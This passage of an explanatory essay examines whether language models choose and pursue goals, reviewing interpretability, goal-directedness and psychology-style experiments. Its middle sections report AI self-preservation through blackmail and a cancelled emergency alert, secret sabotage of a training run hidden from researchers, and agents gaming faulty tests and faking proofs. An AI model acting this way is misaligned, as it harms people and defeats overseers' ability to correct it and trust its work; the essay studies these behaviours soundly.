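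The same steering had a negligible effect on GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Even on the anachronism questions, where a probe predicted its answers well, steering rarely changed them. Cox and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model works out more of its answer while it writes. That seems plausible, but the steering method may not suit this model. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only parts of the network process each token. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because they thought it needed a different technique. They successfully steered two other reasoning models, which is also evidence against a general rule that such models don't commit early.

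### Does early commitment count against choice?

A decision can come before the written reasoning and still be a choice. Before a model writes its first token, it processes the whole prompt through dozens of layers, where it could compare options. The fire commanders Klein studied also settled on most actions without deliberating. If Qwen3-4B declines to call a tool because none of the tools can play music, the decision is based on a good reason even if the model made it before writing anything.

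Early commitment counts against treating the written reasoning as a record of the decision. In the "Baby Shark" example, the reasoning referred to what the user wanted, but the model made the call because researchers had added a vector to its activations. Such experiments show that a model can rationalise a decision it didn't reach through its stated reasons, but not how often it does so without interference. The test with three dots is more informative about ordinary cases, and suggests that the smaller models often didn't need their written reasons.

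Written reasoning sometimes contributes to the answer. On the logic questions, it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. Early probes were also weakest on these questions, which suggests that the model worked out many of the answers as it wrote.

An early commitment would weaken the case for choice more if nothing could change it. Cox and colleagues tested this by replacing correct reasoning with a similar text that supported the wrong answer. The models changed 52% to 78% of their answers on the anachronism questions, but only 10% to 38% on the questions about social behaviour. The early answers were therefore often open to revision, like a person's first inclination. But a model that gives up a correct answer because of a bad argument may be following the most recent text instead of weighing reasons. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test whether good arguments change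 more answers than bad ones.

### Three requirements for weighing alternatives

Evidence from inside a model would support the claim that it weighed alternatives if researchers could show three things about the same decision:

1. The model represented at least two alternatives before it committed to one.
2. Each alternative could drive the output.
3. The selection changed when the reasons for the alternatives changed, and it changed because of those reasons.

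There is some evidence that models represent alternatives. Besides the two rhymes and the two diagnoses, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, studied small models that they had trained to find routes through networks of numbered points. Each problem had two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. For problems the model solved, they measured how much its activations before the answer revealed about the correct route it did not take:

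branch ratio = information about the unused correct route / information about the decoy

A ratio above 1 means the activations carried more information about the unused route. In models trained with standard next-token prediction, the average ratio was 7.6 for short routes and 1.45 for longer ones. But the researchers did not intervene on the activations, so this information may have been a by-product of reading the map, with no influence on the answer.

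There is good evidence for a few examples that each alternative can drive the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote towards "rabbit" normally and towards "habit" when researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature. Such features also partly meet List's condition of causal control, since changing them changed the action. However, these examples, like the addition example, were selected from successful cases.

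Researchers have shown much less about whether reasons determine the selection. In the medical example, the pregnancy features influenced the preeclampsia features most strongly, followed by the blood pressure features, as a sensible diagnosis would require. But the intervention changed the diagnosis itself rather than the evidence for it. In another medical prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested asking a man with swollen ankles about chest pain, which could help distinguish two heart conditions. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had chosen the question for that reason.

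A model weighs alternatives only if the strength of each candidate depends on how well it serves some purpose, such as finishing a poem or diagnosing a patient. Finding two active candidates isn't enough to show this, even if the stronger one is always selected, because the same is true of a greedy decoder.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes a reason and follows its effect through two represented alternatives to the output. The couplet suggests a simple way to do this. Presumably the carrot favours "rabbit" over "habit", so researchers could change the first line to "He saw a cigarette and had to grab it". The rhyming sound would stay the same, but "habit" would now suit the poem better. They could measure the balance between the candidates at the line break:

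balance = activation of "rabbit" − activation of "habit"

The balance should fall when the cigarette replaces the carrot, and more lines should end in "habit". Researchers could then do the following over many runs and many couplets:

- patch only the activations for "cigarette" into the carrot version, to test whether that word alone shifts the balance and the ending
- change the word but hold the activations for both candidates at their original values, to test whether its influence passes through them
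- change an irrelevant word, such as "he" to "she", to check that the balance doesn't shift with every edit

If the ending still changed while both candidates were held fixed, the model would have made at least part of the selection somewhere else.

Even a clear result might reflect mere association, because carrots and rabbits often occur together in training text. A harder test would keep the carrot and add an unfamiliar rule, for example that the judges of a poetry contest deduct a point for each animal whose name has six letters. The model should then avoid "rabbit", but an otherwise identical rule about seven letters should have no such effect. If "rabbit" was still active at the line break but the model wrote towards "habit" only under the six-letter rule, that would be good evidence that it had rejected a familiar option for a reason.

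Outside researchers can't run this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released its weights. Gemma-3-27B is a promising substitute because its weights are open and it uses the line break. But Ma and Rui showed only that it represents a rhyming sound there, so researchers would first have to find out whether it represents two particular words.

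## Does a model pursue goals or act out familiar stories?

Planning a rhyme guides a model for only one line of a poem, but people credit AI agents with goals that last much longer, such as finishing a project or avoiding replacement. In the best-known experiments, models threatened to expose an executive's affair unless the executive called off their shutdown. They may have been protecting a goal or continuing a kind of story that was common in their training text.

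### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would change the price if it learned that customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as any plug, but it isn't an agent because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

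Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended with a probability of 0.75 and slides the opposite way the rest of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants the cheese should start heading left to end up on the right. A mouse that simply runs towards the smell of cheese will keep heading right and usually miss it.

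To count as an agent, the system has to be able to find out about the change. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in cold weather, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But engineers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to consequences, but the trained system generally doesn't, because its policy no longer changes.

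A language model's weights are fixed while people use it, but a user can tell it in a prompt that an action now has a different effect. If the model then acts differently, it has adapted in that case without retraining.

### Measuring a goal in bits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

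Suppose a mouse can go left or right, the cheese is equally often on each side, and the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time wherever it is. A random guess gives each direction a probability of 0.5. The assumption that the mouse wants cheese but sometimes errs gives:

P(direction) = exp(β × value of that direction) / Σ exp(β × value of each direction)

The value is 1 for the side with the cheese and −1 for the other side. This is the softmax formula again, with β in place of 1/T. A higher β means that the mouse pursues the cheese more reliably, and the method uses whichever β predicts the behaviour best. Here that is about 1.10, which gives the cheese side a probability of 0.9. The average improvement per choice is then:

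0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

A mouse that always succeeded would score 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, which scores 0.28 bits (0.19 in natural-log units).

A mouse that always turns left would also score 1 bit if the cheese were always on the left. If the experimenters then place the cheese on a random side, the mouse reaches it half the time. Assuming that the mouse wants cheese now predicts its turns no better than guessing, so its score falls to 0. Watching the mouse for longer without moving the cheese would not have shown that the mouse turns left wherever the cheese is.

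A system also scores 0 for any goal that it can't affect. A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that reliably finds it, because the measure reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a minus sign could distinguish the two.

Because the score compares a model's behaviour with random behaviour, a high score can rule out an accident but not a learned pattern. A language model that reproduced whatever story characters in its position usually do would also be far more predictable than chance, and its actions might happen to serve a goal.

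### Tests with blocks and grids

A model can fail to reach a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

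One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that contained random errors. The researchers tested each skill separately to estimate how tall a tower the model could build. Suppose picking blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm, the model measures well enough to build one of 19 cm, and it actually builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it gained 2 cm over random picking when it could have gained 4 cm.

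Researchers tested eight models in spring 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when finding a block's height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but not to the level it could have reached.

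The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But the test measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, and a model that balanced those aims against the height of the tower would score badly despite having goals.

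Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the task more systematically in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on a grid. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

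The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. On another grid with two equally short routes, the model took the key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. The model therefore seems to have both pursued a goal and followed a familiar pattern on the same kind of task.

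Some of the model's other mistakes may have come from an inaccurate picture of the grid. A probe produced a rough map from the model's activations, and on average about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. But the evidence that the model used the map is weak, because patching a single layer did not change its moves.

### The role-play view

On the role-play view, associated with the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues, a language model is more like an actor than a person with goals. Its training text contains many characters, including fictional AIs, and it has learned how each kind tends to speak and act. A prompt describes a character in a situation, and the model continues the text as that character would. The helpful assistant is one of these characters, though developers have trained the model to play it far more than the others. On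 this view, any choice belongs to the character rather than the model, because a different prompt can make the same weights play a character with opposite aims.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare models with an actor who can improvise as an autocrat or a gangster. The gangster's willingness to kneecap rivals doesn't reveal what the actor wants or how the actor will behave off stage. The comparison may credit models with too much, because an actor has wishes of their own outside the role, whereas Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model has no single identity behind its roles.

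A model that responds to consequences may still be playing a role, because a convincing character responds to consequences too. A novelist who writes about a brilliant chess player has to find good moves, and a model that plays a ruthless executive has to work out which threats would succeed. On this version of the view, role-play can include as much planning as any other behaviour.

The dispute over whether a model pursues goals or acts out familiar stories depends on what stays the same when its character changes. People play roles too, but a doctor usually keeps some aims when acting as a parent or a neighbour. If a model also kept some aims across very different characters, those aims would be hard to attribute to the characters alone.

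Neither answer makes an agent harmless, since a model that plays a blackmailer with a working email account sends a real email.

### Models that blackmailed an executive

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models in simulated companies. In the main scenario, the model controlled a company email account and had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It found one email showing that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m., and others showing that the executive was having an affair.

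*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Llama 4 did so 12% of the time, according to Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie*. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved an executive trapped in a server room. Instructions not to endanger people reduced blackmail and corporate espionage but did not eliminate them.

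A 96% blackmail rate in one scenario doesn't establish that a model has a goal, just as a mouse turning left doesn't show that it's seeking cheese if the cheese is always on the left. Anthropic's researchers did vary the threat, and found misconduct when the model faced replacement, a conflict with its goal, or both. In its written reasoning, Claude considered telling the executive's spouse, emailing the whole company and doing nothing before it settled on blackmail. The researchers cited such reasoning and concluded that models "calculated it as the optimal path". However, models can write convincing reasons for decisions they reached in another way, so this text is only moderate evidence of a calculation.

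Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that such scenarios steer models towards the behaviour the researchers are looking for. They draw a comparison with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof but was responding to unintended cues from its trainer. The blackmail scenario closed off other ways to meet the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They accept that models might scheme, but want studies to include control conditions that could rule out more mundane explanations.

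As one such control, they suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. If the model wavered between the two, the conflict would have the same form as many of the scheming experiments, but nobody would find it alarming. The comparison is useful but not exact, because blackmail harms someone, which should give a model with decent values a reason to behave differently.

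Anthropic had already conceded part of the criticism. Its researchers said they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and real deployments usually offer more options. They also described a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after Chekhov's advice that a gun on stage should eventually go off. A model that reads about a shutdown and an affair may tend to use both.

Their replies to the broader charge are less conclusive. Nolan quotes them as saying that similar results across developers point to a general risk rather than one company's methods. That seems right, but developers train on much of the same text, so a shared story would also produce similar results. Models misbehaved more often when they seemed to believe that the situation was real, which counts against the idea that they treated it as a game. But they could still have been acting out a story, since a character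 in a thriller also believes that the danger is real.

Cases from outside the laboratory would be better evidence. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) mention an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer who had rejected its proposed code, to force the maintainer to accept it. No researcher had written a story for this agent to complete, but online quarrels are familiar stories too, so it may still have been acting one out.

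### Newer models in old and new scenarios

Newer models do much better in the original scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of a prompting method for ethical questions, reran the blackmail and espionage tests. None of the 48 runs included the harmful action, although the output limit cut off some of the blackmail runs before the model finished. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios. The published ones have been famous since 2025, so a model that refuses could now be retrieving the right response, just as a model that makes a threat could be retrieving that.

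Lynch and colleagues wrote new scenarios and found other failures. In one, a fictional research team planned a training run that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected to. Gemini wrote that it had to "intervene subtly" because cancelling the run would alert the team, who would probably restart it. It replaced a file so that the run appeared to succeed but changed nothing that mattered. Gemini secretly sabotaged the run in 11 of 20 trials. Ten of the other eleven models never did.

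In its reasoning, Gemini linked the secrecy to the alert that cancelling openly would trigger. Researchers could test this link by telling the model that cancellations alert nobody and can't be reversed. If it then simply cancelled the run, the alert probably was its reason for secrecy. The model also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It committed sabotage in 7 of those runs and in 4 of the other 8, so the suspicion made little visible difference, though 20 runs are too few to rule out an effect. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so the rates don't show how often models would do this at work.

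### What training text contributes

Anthropic later investigated why its models had resorted to blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools such as email. When a model faced a situation this training didn't cover, it fell back on what it had learned earlier from ordinary text. They think Claude treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act.

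Several of their results support this explanation. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. The different name changed the character but not what sabotage would achieve. The researchers also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

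The Next Web (2026) concludes that the model had learned a pattern and reproduced it when the test matched, so goals aren't needed to explain the behaviour. The results don't fully support this conclusion, because people also choose among behaviours they learned from stories.

Another set of experiments fits poorly with simple pattern matching. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training and measured its average rate of misconduct across three scenarios.

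| Further training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |
| Conversations in which an AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour in dilemmas very similar to the tests helped little, perhaps because the AI in them often ignored the chance to misbehave instead of giving a reason to reject it. Training on conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI had no action to take worked best, with about a tenth as much text, even though these conversations resembled the tests least. If the model had simply copied whatever text the test most resembled, the examples should have helped a lot. The model seems to have learned something general about reasons and applied it to its own actions. A supporter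 of the role-play view can accept this and say that the training improved the character the model plays.

### How cheating spreads among agents

An agent may also copy what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means earning a good score by a method that defeats the purpose of the task. In the basic experiment, agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

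Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a file that listed their teammates' earlier code and whether it had been accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid found that one sentence in the teams' instructions was responsible, a promise that the system would accept any code that passed the tests agents could see. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

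Agents learned from the sentence what would happen if they passed the tests, so the increase is consistent with them pursuing acceptance. They may also have taken the sentence as a hint that passing was what mattered to whoever wrote the instructions.

Seeing another agent cheat had a larger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. They kept cheating on new tasks, so they weren't only copying a particular piece of code. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

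Agents still cheated when they had seen the teammate's cheat rejected, which is the most informative result here. Rejection should deter an agent that cheats to gain acceptance, but not one that imitates its teammates, so the result favours imitation. However, the rejected cheat might also have taught agents that the test was faulty and given them an idea to improve on. To test this, a control group would need to learn about the fault without seeing anyone exploit it.

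Agents can also spread cheating without watching each other directly. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that tried to prove mathematical statements in Lean. One found that it could redefine the symbols in a statement so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The system saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The first agent's behavior looks more like the pursuit of a goal than the later agents' behavior does, because the first agent discovered a new way to get a proof accepted.

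### Preferences that survive rewording

A system with goals should rank outcomes in a reasonably stable way. One requirement is consistency. If a model prefers the train to the plane and the plane to the bus, it should prefer the train to the bus. Someone who answered three such questions by tossing a coin would still be consistent 75% of the time, because only two of the eight possible sets of answers go round in a circle. With ten options and 45 pairs, the chance of a fully consistent ranking is about one in ten million:

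10! / 2⁴⁵ ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁷

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models' choices between pairs of outcomes fit a consistent ranking, and that the fit improves as models get larger. This is good evidence that the choices aren't random. But a rule that always picks the alphabetically first option is also perfectly consistent, and would rank a bus above a plane and a plane above a train. Calling the plane an "aircraft" would move it to first place, so rewording the options would reveal the rule. A forced choice can also make an indifferent model look as if it has a preference.

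The evidence from behaviour is mixed. Everitt and colleagues found that models kept roughly the same order across tasks, and GPT-OSS-20B handled a rotated grid as well as the original. But Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under another name, and Kutasov and colleagues found that adding descriptions of tools to safety training substantially reduced misconduct, even though the tools were no use for the requests. So Claude's good behaviour in conversations had depended partly on the format, which it shouldn't have if it came from a stable preference against causing harm.

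Ward suggests that reinforcement learning makes models pursue goals more coherently, but warns that the goal a model adopts may differ from what its training rewarded. A model trained to write code that passes tests might come to value correct code, a passing result, or neither. Its behavior would look the same in all three cases until it faced a faulty test.

### Varying the consequences and the story separately

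To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would change what an action achieves and the story around it one at a time. In the blackmail scenario, they could add an email showing that the executive has already handed control to someone else and can't stop the shutdown. The affair, the deadline and the threat would remain, but blackmail could no longer prevent the shutdown.

For the second change, researchers could replace the thriller with a dull software maintenance record in which the model can delay its replacement by a method as effective, as forbidden and as harmful as blackmail. If the two methods differed in harm, that difference could explain the result. The table uses invented rates of misconduct to show three patterns the experiment might produce.

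| Version | Goal that persists across stories | Script that ignores consequences | Character with goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller, misconduct would work | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Thriller, misconduct would be useless | 10% | 85% | 10% |
| Dull record, misconduct would work | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Dull record, misconduct would be useless | 5% | 5% | 5% |

All three patterns begin with the same 90% misconduct rate, so the original scenario doesn't distinguish them. In the first pattern, making misconduct useless lowers the rate by an average of 77.5 percentage points, and changing the story lowers it by 7.5. In the second, the figures are 5 and 80. The best version of the role-play view predicts the third pattern, because on that view the model calculates consequences only when the story calls for a schemer.

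Real results would probably be less clear. Models might also avoid useless blackmail because stories rarely include it, so researchers would need to give actions unusual consequences. For example, they could tell the model that the company reverses every decision its executives make under threat, and that only a polite objection will delay the shutdown. A model with the goal of staying in operation should then object politely, even if the story strongly suggests blackmail.

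The third pattern would not show whether the goal belonged to the model or to the character. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with dozens of unrelated characters who have no reason in the text to care about staying switched on. If the model still protected itself whenever that would work, the characters would no longer explain its behavior.

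## Do a model's own reports and reactions count as evidence of choice?

Asking a model whether it chose something is a simpler test, but its answer can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added numbers by a method it had not used, and when researchers steered models toward a decision, the models invented reasons for it. Training text contains many examples of people explaining their choices, so a model could give a convincing explanation whether or not it had chosen anything.

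People's explanations can be wrong too. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) describes a 1970s experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned the pair's position as a reason. Psychologists therefore also study how people react to having made a choice, and some have tried the same experiments on language models.

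### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

People who argue for a position they don't hold often move towards it afterwards. The shift is larger when they believe they chose to make the argument, and sometimes occurs only then. According to cognitive dissonance theory, someone who freely defends a policy they oppose feels uncomfortable about the conflict, and eases the discomfort by coming to like the policy more. They have less need to do so if their boss ordered them to defend it, because they can blame the boss.

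Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for this pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o. In their first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on an unrelated topic, the normal distribution. After each essay, it rated Putin's leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic effectiveness and his vision on seven-point scales. The ratings were about one standard deviation higher after a positive essay, and about one lower after a negative essay, than after an unrelated essay.

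The second study had 900 runs, 150 in each of six groups. In some groups, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In others, they told it that it could "freely choose" between a positive and a negative essay, but added that they already had more of one kind, so the other would be more useful. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
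|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Cohen's d, a common measure of the size of an effect, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups:

Ordered: d = (0.846 + 0.913) / 0.545 ≈ 3.23

Told it could choose: d = (1.241 + 1.081) / 0.556 ≈ 4.18

Lehr and colleagues say that research on people doesn't produce effects this large. One likely reason is that effect size is calculated by dividing by the variation in responses, and 150 runs of one model vary much less than 150 people do. The difference between the two conditions is more informative. Telling GPT-4o that it could choose widened the gap between the ratings by about a third, so most of the gap was already there when the model was following orders. In people, orders usually produce little change.

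The researchers told GPT-4o that the ratings were an unrelated task and asked for its "true perceptions", so that it would be less likely to give the answer it thought they wanted. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating couldn't influence the next. GPT-4o might also have written better essays when it was told it could choose, and then found its own arguments more persuasive. To check this, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive they were. Adjusting for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect.

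The prompt steered GPT-4o to one essay even when it offered a choice. This was reasonable, because if the model had picked freely, it might have written positive essays in the runs where it already leaned towards Putin, and it would have been unclear whether the essay had changed the rating. The study therefore tests how GPT-4o reacts to being told it has a choice, and it could react that way without choosing anything.

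Lehr and colleagues say their results don't show that GPT-4o has consciousness or free will, and they think it is probably mimicking people. They also argue that if choice affects the ratings, there must be an agent who chooses, at least as a point of reference, so GPT-4o has developed a functional analogue of a self. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because a model could learn from human writing that volunteers defend what they did more warmly than people following orders, and reproduce the difference without having a self.

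### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins, Elson and Hussey, 2025) repeated the first study three times, changing only whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user supplied it. The ratings moved towards the essay in both cases. Dissonance depends on a conflict with one's own behaviour, so it can't explain why GPT-4o changed its rating after reading somebody else's essay. A simpler explanation is that a model's output depends on all the text in front of it, and a page of praise for Putin makes further praise more likely.

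This objection is strong against the first study but weaker against the second. Cummins and colleagues didn't compare choice with orders, so their experiments don't explain why the offer of a choice widened the gap. They explain it by relying on earlier findings that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's output.

However, an arbitrary change in wording would not usually strengthen the essay's effect in both directions, as the offer of a choice did. Compared with the ratings after an unrelated essay, it moved the positive group 0.29 further up and the negative group 0.27 further down. If the new wording had simply made GPT-4o rate Putin more favorably, all the ratings would have risen. The cause could have been the idea of choice, or the remark that one essay would be more useful, which might have made GPT-4o more inclined to give pleasing answers.

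In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny that they treated GPT-4o as a person, pointing out that they had described its behaviour as mimicry. They also present new data that they say invalidate the evidence behind the criticism. But they claim in the reply's full title that GPT "reveals cognitive dissonance", which is stronger than claiming that it mimics dissonance.

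An experiment that varied both authorship and choice would help settle the dispute. Researchers could give GPT-4o an essay by someone else and say that the writer had either chosen the topic or been ordered to cover it. If talk of choice widened the gap as much for that essay as for GPT-4o's own, GPT-4o would be reacting to the idea of choice in general. If it widened the gap only for GPT-4o's own essays, that would be better evidence that the model treats its own actions differently.

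### Answers labelled as the model's own

Another experiment did find that a model treats its own answers differently. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to pick the correct latitude of a city from two options. They then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was, and asked for a final answer. The researchers had invented the other model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. Gemma could see its own first answer in half of the conditions, and saw "xx" in its place in the rest.

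Gemma changed its answer much less often when it could see what it had said before. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias. The bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model of similar size.

| What the researchers said about the first answer | Changed when hidden | Changed when shown |
|---|---|---|
| It was Gemma's own | 32.5% | 13.1% |
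| It came from another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

The small difference in the second row is not statistically significant. If Gemma had been anchoring on any answer it was shown, the other model's answer should have had the same effect as its own.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma was just copying its earlier answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the false answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real one, so it must have processed the question again. In another version, they invented the cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma still favored its earlier answer, which counts against the idea that it did so only because text in the prompt has more influence than facts stored in its weights.

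The experiment also shows how well Gemma responds to reasons. Suppose it is 80% confident in its first answer, and a model that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first answer is right should fall to:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

Gemma should therefore keep its answer, but when it couldn't see that answer, it usually switched unless its initial confidence had been above about 96%. It often switched even when the adviser was only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss. Still, it switched more often as the adviser's stated accuracy rose, and less often when it had been more confident. So Gemma responded to relevant reasons, though it gave disagreement far too much weight.

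Keshet requires a responsible agent to regard its actions as its own, and a choice-supportive bias is a rudimentary version of this. However, Gemma could identify whose answer it was only from the label in the prompt. People who write down an answer usually defend it later, and a model could learn to do the same with any text labelled as its own. A stricter test would falsely label an answer and check whether the model detected the error.

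### Swapped choices

In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap what a person chose for something else and ask the person to explain the choice. In the best-known version, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had rejected.

Wu repeated this with 50 people who compared pairs of chatbot answers. On four of their 20 trials, the page asking for their reasons showed the answer they had turned down. They missed 91% of the swaps. One participant had picked an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

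Wu then gave 200 pairs of answers to each of 15 models. After a model picked one answer from a pair, Wu sent a calm message congratulating it on preferring the other and asking why that one was better. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

Most of the models did better than the people, but they had an easier task because their original choice and their reasons for it were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models state only their choice, without reasons, the share of false statements that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models became significantly worse, while six remained almost perfect. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have relied on comparing the false statement with its earlier explanation. The models that remained accurate could have reread their one-word choice, which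 requires no memory of having made it.

Mild pressure had a much larger effect. When a message correctly stated which answer the model had preferred but said the other was much better, 13 models gave up their preference in a median of 91.4% of cases. A model can therefore abandon its choice as soon as someone disagrees, even when the conversation correctly states what it picked.

Choice blindness is poor evidence about whether a choice took place. People who miss a swapped photograph still chose a face a few seconds earlier, so a model that misses a swap may have made a choice too. And a model that spots every swap may only be good at checking a transcript. The experiments are better evidence about explanations, since they show that both people and models can fluently explain choices they never made.

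### Inserting a concept into a model's activations

Researchers can't judge whether a model's report about an internal state is accurate unless they know what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) created known states by inserting concepts into the activations of Anthropic's models, then asked the models whether they noticed anything.

To find the activations for a concept such as bread, Lindsey used a simple subtraction:

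concept vector = activations for "Tell me about bread" − average activations for the same request about other words

Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added a vector for a concept to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. In one example, the vector came from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own text.

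Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey inserted it at the layer and strength that worked best. When he inserted nothing, none of Anthropic's released models reported an inserted thought in 100 trials. Some variants trained to avoid refusing requests gave many false alarms, and models that had gone through only the first stage of training did no better than chance overall.

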